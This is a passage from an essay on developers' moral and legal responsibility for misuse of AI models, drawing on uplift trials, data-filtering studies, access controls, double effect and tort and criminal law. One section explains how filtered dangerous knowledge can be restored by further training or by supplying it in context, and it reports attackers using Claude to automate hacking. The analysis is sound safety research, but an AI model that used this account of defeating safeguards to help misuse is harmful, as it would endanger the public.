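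The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). People with models were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with the models cutting a beginner's chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

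The researchers planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group would succeed. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected lower rates, 12 and 27 per cent. All of them overestimated how many beginners would succeed and how much the models would help. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

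Hong and colleagues also looked for subtler effects. In growing cells, one of the three core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and more of the model group than of the internet group got at least as far as each of 21 of them.

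As in the table of invented models, counting only complete successes hid partial progress. The participants with models got further through the procedure. Beginners who are getting further but still failing may need only a somewhat better model to finish. But the last steps may be hard for reasons that no chatbot can help with. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

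We can't learn much about later models from the trial. Participants mostly used models available in June 2025, and the companies released two new ones before the trial finished. Better models might remove several of the obstacles participants faced, such as the wrong genetic sequences that models often gave when asked for help with the cloning task. People are also getting better at using models, and these participants had only four hours of training and could not study at home. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, or the effect of giving models specialised tools.

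The trial also didn't test everything an attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as a single project, so a real attack would be harder than the trial. But a trained biologist with hostile intentions might get much more from a model than a beginner would, because she could recognise its mistakes.

A developer in early 2026 could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into virologists. It could not cite it as evidence that its own new model was safe. (The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped to fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over its design.)

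### When ignorance is no excuse

So far, foresight has meant what a developer expected or could have worked out. Developers who don't try to work it out, like the managers who never thought about poisons, are hardly in the same position as those who investigated carefully and were wrong.

People are to blame for not knowing something if they had good reason to find it out earlier and failed to. Suppose a driver has an accident because she didn't know her brakes were worn. She may be innocent if a garage had checked them the week before, but not if they had been grinding for a month and she ignored the noise. She knew equally little at the moment of the accident in both cases, so the difference must lie in what she did before it.

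By this standard, developers have had good reason to check for dangerous skills since at least 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues wrote that skills might appear without warning and that many would stay hidden until somebody looked for them. Unpredictability is better seen as a reason to test than as the excuse it is often taken to be, because developers who know they can't predict what a model will be able to do ought to check before they release it.

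Companies might also use these findings in a suspiciously one-sided way. Ganguli and colleagues note that scaling laws make large models a safer investment, because developers can rely on more computation to produce a more capable model. A company that uses this prediction to raise money expects general improvement, and it knows that some dangerous skills come from the same abilities as useful ones. It therefore can't claim that it expected nothing, though it may not know which dangerous skills will emerge.

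How much a developer should spend on finding out depends on what it would do with the answer. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that release would save an expected 100 lives and that a mass poisoning would kill 3,000 people. Before testing, the laboratory thinks it 90 per cent likely that the model gives poisoners little help, in which case the chance of a mass poisoning is 2 per cent. It thinks it 10 per cent likely that the model gives them a lot of help, in which case the chance is 10 per cent. Giving every death full weight, release is worth

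- 100 − 0.02 × 3,000 = +40 lives if the model gives little help
- 100 − 0.10 × 3,000 = −200 lives if it gives a lot

Without a test, the expected value of release is 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200, or 16 lives, so the laboratory would release the model. With a perfectly reliable test, the laboratory could release the model only if the test showed that it gives little help, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 40, or 36 lives. The test therefore saves an expected 20 lives. A real test would save fewer because it would sometimes be wrong and would cause delay, but a laboratory would still need a very good reason to skip it to save a week.

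In this example, releasing the model without the test meets the fourth condition of double effect, because the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm, but it fails the demand to avoid the harm where possible. Managers can therefore weigh benefit and harm sincerely and correctly, given the information they have, and still be to blame for not gathering more information.

A developer can also test a great deal and still be culpably ignorant. It might give credit only for perfect answers, use too few questions, or allow the model so little time and so few tools that it fails. Such tests are worse than none if managers treat a low score as proof of safety. But the duty to investigate has limits. Nobody can test every possible request, and a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes eight weeks of other people's time for each set of models. If a developer has looked hard for the dangers it had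 reason to expect, and a user then finds one nobody had thought of, the developer should explain what it did and fix the problem, but it may deserve no blame.

### Whether testing makes a developer more responsible

Suppose two laboratories build identical models. The first tests its model and finds that it gives real help to poisoners. The second decides not to test, because its managers would rather not know. If responsibility depended only on what people actually foresaw, as in Sidgwick's wide sense of intention, the second laboratory would bear less responsibility than the first, and developers would have a reason not to test their models.

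This is a good argument against judging developers only by what they actually foresaw. The second laboratory's managers suspected enough to avoid the test, and that suspicion was a reason to run it. If the poisonings were reasonably foreseeable, both laboratories are accountable for them. The second is also accountable for deliberately avoiding the test.

Testing changes what a developer has to do next. Before testing, it has a general duty to take sensible precautions. Once it knows which requests produce dangerous answers, it has a specific duty to address them, and it can no longer say that the danger was speculative. If it releases the model unchanged, it probably deserves more blame than a developer that was careless about testing, because it knew how serious the danger was. Its fault lies in the release, however, and it could have avoided this by acting on the test results.

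The managers who would rather not know are more like managers who release a model after a bad result. They avoided the test so that they could release the model whatever the result would have been, which shows much the same disregard for the victims, along with some concern for their own reputation. Whether they deserve as much blame may depend on how strongly they suspected the danger. If they thought a dangerous result was nearly certain, they hardly differ from people who knew.

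A developer that publishes its results also changes what its competitors can foresee. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute wrote that other developers were likely to build models with similar skills. Anthropic could perhaps say in early 2026 that it had not expected a general model to become so good at attacking software, but a company that built a comparable model after April could not, even if nobody there had trained it to attack anything.

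## Whether the benefit could be had without the danger

A developer that cannot claim that a dangerous skill surprised it may still argue that the skill came with the useful ones, and that nobody knows how to get the useful ones alone. This is a good defence if it is true, but good intentions won't help the developer if it is false, because the doctrine of double effect never excused a side effect that the agent could reasonably have avoided.

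### Walzer's double intention

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that the traditional doctrine is too permissive. He gives the example of a soldier named Richards, who was clearing the cellars of a village by throwing bombs into them. Enemy soldiers were using many of the cellars, but civilians might have been hiding in others. Bombing without warning would have been quicker and safer for Richards. The four conditions would have allowed it, because any civilian deaths would have served no purpose of his and, Walzer is willing to assume, would not have been out of proportion to the military gain. But Richards shouted a warning first, and Walzer thinks this was what we expect of a soldier, not heroism.

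Walzer revises the condition about intention. In his version, the agent aims only at the good effect and, "aware of the evil involved, he seeks to minimize it, accepting costs to himself." Walzer calls this a double intention. He thinks that merely not intending civilian deaths is too easy, since soldiers in battle are usually thinking only about the enemy. The managers of an AI laboratory, who are usually thinking about their customers, would find it just as easy not to intend a poisoning carried out with their model's help.

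This duty of care is separate from the comparison of good and bad effects. An army that has taken every possible precaution must still call off an attack if it expects to kill too many civilians for the target to be worth it. Even when the expected deaths are few enough to justify the attack, the army must still try to reduce them.

Walzer limits the risk soldiers must accept to roughly the point where any more would almost certainly doom the operation or cause such heavy losses that the army could not repeat it. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which was more dangerous for them but made their bombs more accurate. Sending saboteurs on foot would have spared more civilians, but hardly anyone could have kept up such raids for long. At Vemork in Norway, the planners thought a single raid would be enough to stop a plant from making heavy water for German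 atomic research. They sent commandos instead of bombers because commandos were less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. The Germans later resumed production under much tighter security, and American planes bombed the plant, killing 22 Norwegian civilians.

According to McMahan, the dominant view among just-war theorists is that combatants must, up to a point, accept a greater risk to themselves to avoid imposing a smaller one on civilians. These theorists disagree about where that point lies.

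Walzer's rule for armies seems to apply with more force to an AI developer. He compares an army to a gas company repairing the pipes under his street. He has a right to have its workmen follow strict safety standards, though an imminent explosion in the next street might justify relaxing them. In war, he says, the standards are always looser. A developer works in peacetime, and its precautions take money and time but don't put its staff's lives at risk.

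The words "to himself" limit Walzer's rule to losses that fall on the laboratory. Filtering the training data may use computing power, delay the model and reduce sales, and under the rule, the laboratory must accept these losses unless they would make the project fail. But the filter may also make the model worse at helping students and drug researchers. That loss falls on other people, so it belongs in the comparison of good and bad effects. A developer that rejects a precaution should therefore say whose loss it is trying to avoid.

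### Taking the dangerous text out

The most direct way to train a model in chemistry but not in poisons is to leave text about poisons out of its training data. Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers use a *classifier*, a much smaller model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. They drop every document that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more useful text.

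Three groups have tested this by training models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on the original. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted to make freely downloadable models safer by removing biology relevant to weapons from the training data. They searched each document for a list of suspect terms. Over 90 per cent of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking, and a classifier could check the rest. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data.

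Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, which filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier and found that a classifier's high test score did not guarantee that it would filter well. The one that did best on specially written test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they tried using it to recheck the documents flagged by one that needed less. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than a model trained without filtering.

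Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and fragments of words (tokens) from the training data instead of whole documents. They had good reason to think that short passages matter, because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from a few French phrases quoted in its English training documents. A document-level filter must either keep such a page, including the phrase, or remove all of it. Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology.

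| Material removed | Largest model | Unwanted knowledge after filtering | Cost to useful skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-relevant biology | 6.9 billion parameters | No better than chance on the harder form of the test | None apparent outside biology |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Medium" (no figure published) | 30.8% correct, down from 33.7%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant loss |
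| Medicine, as a stand-in | 1.8 billion parameters | About chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects |

Chen and colleagues describe their result as a 33 per cent reduction, because the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8. But even the unfiltered model was not much better than guessing, so we can't tell from this experiment how well the same filter would work on a model that was good at the subject.

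On the standard test O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, although random guessing would score 25. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering reduced the model's score to chance only in a harder version, where the model had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. On the multiple-choice version, filtering helped, but a safeguard added after training did somewhat better.

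Removing tokens had the largest effect. An unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to match Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model on medical text. When they removed whole documents instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

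Filtering worked better as Rathi and Radford's models got larger, which is encouraging because commercial models are much larger. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a great deal from the few dangerous passages that the filter misses. All three experiments also measured what models could say about a subject, not what a person could do with their help, and Hong and colleagues' trial with beginners showed that these can be very different.

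### Putting the knowledge back

A filter is of limited use if a poisoner can easily restore what it removed. Anyone who has downloaded a model can train it further, and O'Brien and colleagues tried this on their own filtered models. The models still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Some failed quickly even when the further training used ordinary encyclopedia articles, so a user could have removed them by accident.

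O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not very many, since somebody who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They think finding good training material may be harder. The fairly harmless questions and documents they used had cost their makers more than $200,000.

A user can also supply the missing information himself. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models did well on questions about weapons-relevant biology. An AI agent that can search the web could find such passages. The researchers point out that a person with the same search tool could find them too, so the model may give him little uplift. Still, a beginner may need help to understand what he finds. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of such text, made the filtered models much less likely to use the passages.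 But no combination of safeguards held up when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

Filtering therefore makes misuse harder and more expensive without ruling it out. That is no reason for the laboratory to dismiss filtering, just as Richards's warning was worth giving even though he could not be sure that everyone in the cellar would hear or understand it.

### Facts and abilities

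The experiments so far concern factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that other researchers had much less success making models safer by removing toxic text. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in only a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. They call this a hypothesis, and they did not test hacking or persuasion.

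Filtering is still likely to work badly for those skills. If nobody tells a model which compounds are poisonous, it has to work that out from other chemistry, which is difficult. Hacking is different if, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview, the skill comes from general improvements in a model's abilities. A developer could delete every article about hacking without losing any of those improvements. Some of them probably came from practice on programming problems during post-training, which a filter on the pretraining text would not affect.

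Persuasion is even harder to separate from the skills that make a model useful. The ability to produce relevant information quickly, which the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed, did not come from a small set of documents that a developer could leave out, and a model without it would be a poor teacher. The developer can at least avoid making the problem worse by not rewarding the model for changing people's minds.

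Chemistry probably lies in between. A filter can remove descriptions of particular poisons, but a model may fill some of the gaps from the general chemistry it has learned. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to remove much more chemistry, and drug researchers would lose the most. Rathi and Radford found a mild version of this problem: when they removed medicine, biology was the only other subject to suffer. They also point out that their classifier looks for text *about* the unwanted subject, which is not always the text that makes a model good at it.

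A little algebra shows why this matters for the laboratory's decision. Suppose that releasing a model would save an expected *B* lives and cost an expected *H* lives. A filter removes a share *b* of the benefit and a share *h* of the harm. Release with the filter is then worth

(1 − *b*)*B* − (1 − *h*)*H*

In the earlier example, *B* was 100 and *H* was 150, and the filter removed 10 per cent of the benefit and 80 per cent of the harm. Release went from a loss of 50 lives to a gain of 60. But if the benefit and the harm come from the same ability, then weakening that ability might reduce both by the same share. In that case *b* equals *h*, and the expression becomes

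(1 − *b*)(*B* − *H*)

Removing half the ability leaves a loss of 25 lives, removing 90 per cent leaves a loss of 5, and only removing all of it brings the loss to zero. A filter can make an unacceptable release acceptable only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If the release was already acceptable, a filter that removes the same share of each makes it less valuable.

For facts about poisons, then, there is good reason to doubt a developer's claim that it could not have had the benefit without the danger. The claim is much more plausible for hacking and persuasion, at least as far as the training data is concerned.

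### Choosing who gets the skill

A developer that can't separate a useful skill from a dangerous one may still be able to limit access to people who would use it well. Banks similarly let staff into the vault but not customers.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a group of partners, mainly large technology companies, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. The fullest outside account of this release, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that attackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90 per cent of a hacking operation. Anthropic therefore had some reason not to rely only on training the model to refuse bad requests.

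The restriction was expensive for Anthropic. The company promised $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software. It also gave up the chance to sell its most capable hacking model more widely. Under Walzer's rule, an agent should accept costs like these.

The arrangement also had drawbacks for those it left out. IAPS objects that the partners did not appear to include the main makers of equipment that runs power grids and water treatment plants, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric. Many open-source projects have no money to look for flaws, even though large companies build products on them. Because Anthropic did not publish a full list of participants, outsiders could not tell how much of the help reached these projects. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6. An independent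 researcher was unlikely to spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws in a project that could pay little or nothing for finding them.

A head start helps only defenders who can use it. Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can work out the flaw and target anyone who has not yet installed the patch. According to figures IAPS cites, the average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026. In one survey of organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 per cent installed patches at least once a month. The head start is also short. IAPS estimated in April that Chinese developers might match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner.

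OpenAI chose to give more people access but check their identities. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme, announced in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, that gives users more help with security work once they have verified who they are. Teams that need still more help can apply for an invitation. Automated monitors check everyone else's use for signs of an attack. OpenAI concedes that these monitors may disrupt honest programmers' work while it adjusts them, and that such restrictions have obstructed people acting in good faith in the past.

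By June OpenAI had several levels of access. *Daybreak* (2026) recommends the general model GPT-5.5, with trusted access, for most people who defend computer systems. A special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is for defenders who have passed stricter checks and accept closer monitoring. It refuses less and is more capable. In one test it turned 39.5 per cent of the known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26 per cent for the ordinary model. Security companies can also build the general model into their products, so that their customers benefit without using it directly. Controlling access therefore allowed OpenAI to offer a more dangerous skill than it would presumably have offered everyone.

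OpenAI argues that nobody should concentrate the best defensive tools in a few hands. This argument could be used against partner-only release, though OpenAI has a product to sell. OpenAI's programme also addresses part of IAPS's complaint about open-source software. More than 30 projects, including curl and Python, have agreed to join a scheme in which paid security researchers check the model's findings before passing them on.

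Identity checks don't reveal what a user plans to do. Someone with a legitimate job may still misuse the model, and a thief may take over her account. Even so, checks can greatly reduce the expected harm, because they reduce the number of users. On the invented figures used earlier, a laboratory with 50,000 verified users instead of 50 million would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of having a poisoner among them. The chance would be somewhat higher if people with bad intentions are especially keen to apply, and lower if the checks catch most of them.

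### Using both methods

Once a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, it can no longer limit who uses it. Removing dangerous text from the training data is one of the few precautions that still work after publication, so a developer that plans to publish its model has much more reason to do this than one that runs its model on its own computers and monitors how people use it.

Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it gives everybody a model with the same abilities. A developer can get around this by offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest. The developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material instead of starting from scratch. Anthropic also reports work on confining dual-use knowledge to a removable part of the model, which might produce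 both versions with one training run.

The combination would suit the invented laboratory well. A filter that removed detailed knowledge of poisons would matter mainly to the drug researchers, who are far fewer than the students and mostly work for universities or companies that can vouch for them. In the earlier calculation, the filter reduced the value of the treatment from 200 lives to 180. If registered researchers could use the complete model, the laboratory might recover most of that loss while keeping most of the protection.

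### Leaving the material in

A laboratory that trained a model in 2020 on nearly all the text it could find did not really decide to include the passages about poisons. It took the web as it was, and it had little evidence that leaving those passages out would have helped. Several groups have since published filters that seem to work, so a laboratory that includes such passages now is choosing to, and it has to justify that choice as well as the decision to train a model at all.

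A company that doesn't filter this material out of its training data may have a good justification. The published experiments used small models, and a company with a much larger one can't assume that its results would be the same. It might find that an effective filter would ruin the model for medical research, or that checking users protects the public equally well. But it would have to test this, for instance by training a pair of smaller models with and without the material, as in the published experiments. The lack of proof that filtering works at its scale is a weak excuse, because it is one of the few companies that could test it.

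Some justifications for not taking a precaution are poor. The filtering that O'Brien and colleagues describe added less than 1 per cent to the computation, so computation is unlikely to be the obstacle. Walzer would also expect an agent to accept much more than a delay of a few weeks for the sake of strangers' lives.

Outsiders often can't tell which choice a company has made. "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it," Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, said of the large AI companies in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). She thinks they keep quiet partly for competitive reasons and partly because they worry about copyright claims. One exception is OpenAI, which, Fortune notes, has said it filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for a model it published for download. That makes it harder for another developer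 of downloadable models to say filtering is impractical.

Leaving the material in still doesn't make poisoning one of the laboratory's aims. Managers who rejected the filter to save money would be just as pleased as before to hear that nobody had been poisoned.

On the traditional version of double effect, these managers meet the condition about intention but fail the separate requirement to avoid the harm where possible. On Walzer's version, they fail on intention too, because he requires them both to aim at something good and to try to protect the people their model might harm. They had the first intention, but they showed they lacked the second when they turned down a way to protect those people that required little sacrifice.

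## How the law treats purpose, knowledge and carelessness

Managers who reject a cheap filter may be held legally responsible for deaths they did not aim to cause. Some crimes and civil claims require proof that the defendant aimed at the harm. For others, it is enough that the defendant knew the harm would happen or should have noticed the risk.

### Four mental states

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures. The Code has no legal force of its own, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states with culpability provisions that it influenced. New Hampshire uses the Code's four mental states (New Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*). The table applies them to deaths that follow from releasing the invented laboratory's model.

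| Mental state | The Code's test for a result | The laboratory's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposely | Causing it is the person's "conscious object" | They hope for poisonings that will frighten legislators |
| Knowingly | He is aware that it is "practically certain" | They release the model although they are all but sure that it will lead to a death |
| Recklessly | He "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | They know of a 5 per cent chance of a mass poisoning and reject a cheap filter |
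| Negligently | He "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" | They never think about poisons |

Under the Code, "intentionally" means "purposely," so the tactical bomber kills civilians knowingly but not intentionally. Outside war, the Code treats both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. It does the same for reckless killings that show extreme indifference to the value of human life, and the indifferent managers seem to come close to that description.

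The word "unjustifiable" requires a comparison much like the one in the fourth condition of double effect. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation consciously takes a substantial risk with her patient's life, but she is not reckless if the patient needs the operation. Under the Code, recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. This makes criminal negligence harder to prove than ordinary negligence in a civil suit.

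The Code gives little protection to managers who avoid a test because they would rather not know the result. Where an offence requires knowledge of a fact, it is enough that the person is aware of a "high probability" that the fact is true, unless they actually believe it is false. If the managers thought it highly likely that their model already gave poisoners working instructions, a court could treat them as knowing it.

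Besides a guilty state of mind, a prosecutor would have to show that the laboratory caused the death despite the poisoner's own choice, or that it was his accomplice. The Code makes someone an accomplice only if he helps with the *purpose* of promoting or facilitating the offence. Knowledge is therefore enough for murder when a person does the killing himself, but not when he helps somebody else to kill. On a strict reading, Duff's gunsmith is not an accomplice, because he wants only his profit.

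### When foresight counts as intention

English law uses a wider idea of intention. In *Regina v. Woollin*, a 1998 House of Lords case, a man had lost his temper and thrown his three-month-old son on to a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended harm he did not want. The trial judge told them they could find this intention if the man had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

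The Lords, then the highest court, held that the judge had set the standard too low. A jury may find intention in such a case only if death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant appreciated this. Lord Steyn wrote that the judge's phrase had "blurred the line between intention and recklessness", which is also the line between murder and manslaughter. The Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter.

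They also replaced "infer" with "find" in the standard direction to juries on intention. Lord Steyn took the direction to mean that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Its wording is more cautious, because it allows jurors to find intention in such cases but does not require them to.

The threshold was once lower. In *Hyam* (1975), the Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. The trial judge had told the jury that foresight of a high probability was enough. Since *Woollin*, English murder law has accepted about half of Sidgwick's proposal. It can treat consequences as intended if a person foresees them as certain, but not if he foresees them as merely probable.

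The test matters only when the result was not the defendant's aim. Study guidance from Oxford University Press explains that a man who acts in order to kill someone intends the death even if he thinks he will probably fail. The managers who hoped for poisonings could therefore intend them even if the chance was small, while managers who merely foresaw that chance would not.

A defendant who did not intend a result can still be punished for causing it. Lord Steyn considered a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team. The terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, so a murder charge might fail, but a judge can impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

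On the invented figures, a laboratory with 50 million users is about 99 per cent sure that one of them will poison someone. This looks close to virtual certainty, but *Woollin* concerned what would happen to one baby rather than a forecast about many customers. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, suggests limiting intention based on substantial certainty to cases where the victim is a particular person or belongs to a small group in one place. Otherwise a company that built enough bridges would count as intending the deaths of its workers, because it can predict that some of them will fall.

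### Betamax, Grokster and Cox

Copyright law has produced some of the clearest American rulings on companies that know some of their customers will break the law. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 25 March 2026, Justice Clarence Thomas built on two earlier cases.

In *Sony* (1984), copyright owners sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people could use it to copy television programmes unlawfully. The Court ruled for Sony because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In *Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses, but they had promoted it as a tool for infringement. The Court held that a jury could find them liable.

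Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices that people had used its connections to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and its policy allowed it to cut them off completely after 13 notices. The music companies said it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

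The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if "it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can show this in two ways:

- The provider *induced* infringement, by actively encouraging it through specific acts.
- The provider *tailored* its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

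Cox had done neither. Thomas quoted a 1911 case holding that a seller's "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans was not enough. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa thinks the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for over 50 years. Under that test, a company could be liable if it had knowledge and made a material contribution.

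If the same rule applied to poisonings, the original laboratory would win easily, since its model has many lawful uses and nobody there encourages poisoners. The indifferent managers would win too. Even the managers who hoped for poisonings might win if they kept the hope to themselves and encouraged no one, because a private wish doesn't prove inducement or tailoring. The rule, like Bratman's tests, requires evidence of an aim in what people do.

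### How much a supplier has to know

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to inducement and tailoring. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, an internet company could sell a connection to a man who says his last provider cut him off for piracy, without risking liability. She also pointed out that Congress had offered internet providers legal protection if they adopted a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. That offer gives them little reason to adopt such a policy if they face no liability anyway.

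Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted infringement. Under that older doctrine, a helper must intend the wrong to succeed, but a court can sometimes infer intent from what the helper knew. She cited the second *Restatement of Torts*, which treats a person as desiring a result if he knows that it is "certain, or substantially certain" and goes ahead. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. The gunsmith who is not a criminal accomplice under the *Model Penal Code* might therefore still owe the victim damages.

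This kind of knowledge has to be specific. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that social media companies had helped ISIS carry out an attack by hosting its posts and promoting them through their algorithms. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the plaintiffs did not allege that the companies had given ISIS special treatment and because the companies' connection to the attack was remote.

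Mexico lost a similar case, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), against American gun manufacturers whose weapons had reached drug cartels. The Court had "little doubt" that some dealers were selling guns unlawfully and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify particular criminal sales, and the manufacturers sold through middlemen they did not control. Mexico would have needed to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance" to succeed with such a general accusation.

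Cox's knowledge of its customers stopped at a similar point. It knew which connection someone had used to infringe copyright, but not whether the infringer was the subscriber, her son or a neighbour with the password. In Sotomayor's view, Cox therefore could not have intended to help a particular infringer.

A laboratory that knows only that one user in 50 million is likely to kill someone resembles the gun manufacturers, however accurate its forecast. But a laboratory that runs its own model can know much more than Cox did. Suppose a customer asks for a poison that doctors will not detect and names the person he wants to kill. If an employee reads the conversation and lets the model keep helping him, the laboratory is much closer to Sotomayor's gun example. Under the majority's test in *Cox*, if it applied, knowing about the conversation would still not make the laboratory liable without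 inducement or tailoring.

### Why these cases leave negligence open

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, *Cox* will generally make it harder to hold AI companies and other online platforms liable for their users' infringement. This prediction is about copyright, so it does not imply that someone injured by a poisoner will find it harder to sue a developer for carelessness.

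In all three recent cases, the plaintiffs wanted to hold a company liable for another person's wrong as if it had joined in. A negligence claim concerns the company's own conduct. Thomas stressed that a provider is not liable for contributing to infringement merely because it failed to take steps against it, but a negligence plaintiff has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps against an injury.

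The cases also arose under different statutes. The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and the Court was "loath to expand" the forms of liability that earlier judges had recognised. *Taamneh* concerned a federal anti-terrorism law. In Mexico's case, a federal law bars most suits against gun manufacturers over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico argued aiding and abetting to bring its suit within an exception. Negligence is mainly a matter of state law, and these rulings do not require state courts to adopt a copyright rule about intent.

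### The duty to take care

The third *Restatement of Torts* identifies three main factors for deciding whether someone took reasonable care: how likely harm foreseeably was, how severe it would foreseeably be, and how burdensome the precautions were. Judge Learned Hand had expressed much the same idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if

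*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss.

In the earlier example, a filter cut the chance of a poisoning that would kill 3,000 people from 5 to 1 per cent. On the right-hand side, *P* is the reduction of 0.04, so the filter saves an expected 120 lives. The filter also means that a treatment with a 50 per cent chance of success would save 20 fewer people if it worked, a burden of 10 expected lives. A laboratory that leaves the filter out is negligent by a wide margin, whatever its managers wanted. Judges and juries seldom do such sums, and they would also consider the money the filter costs.

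The poisoner's crime does not automatically end the laboratory's responsibility. Under the same *Restatement*, conduct can lack reasonable care because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may have to compensate a tenant whom an intruder attacks. The plaintiff must still prove that the missing precaution would have made a difference. If the poisoner could have got the same help from any library, the model gave him little uplift and the claim may fail.

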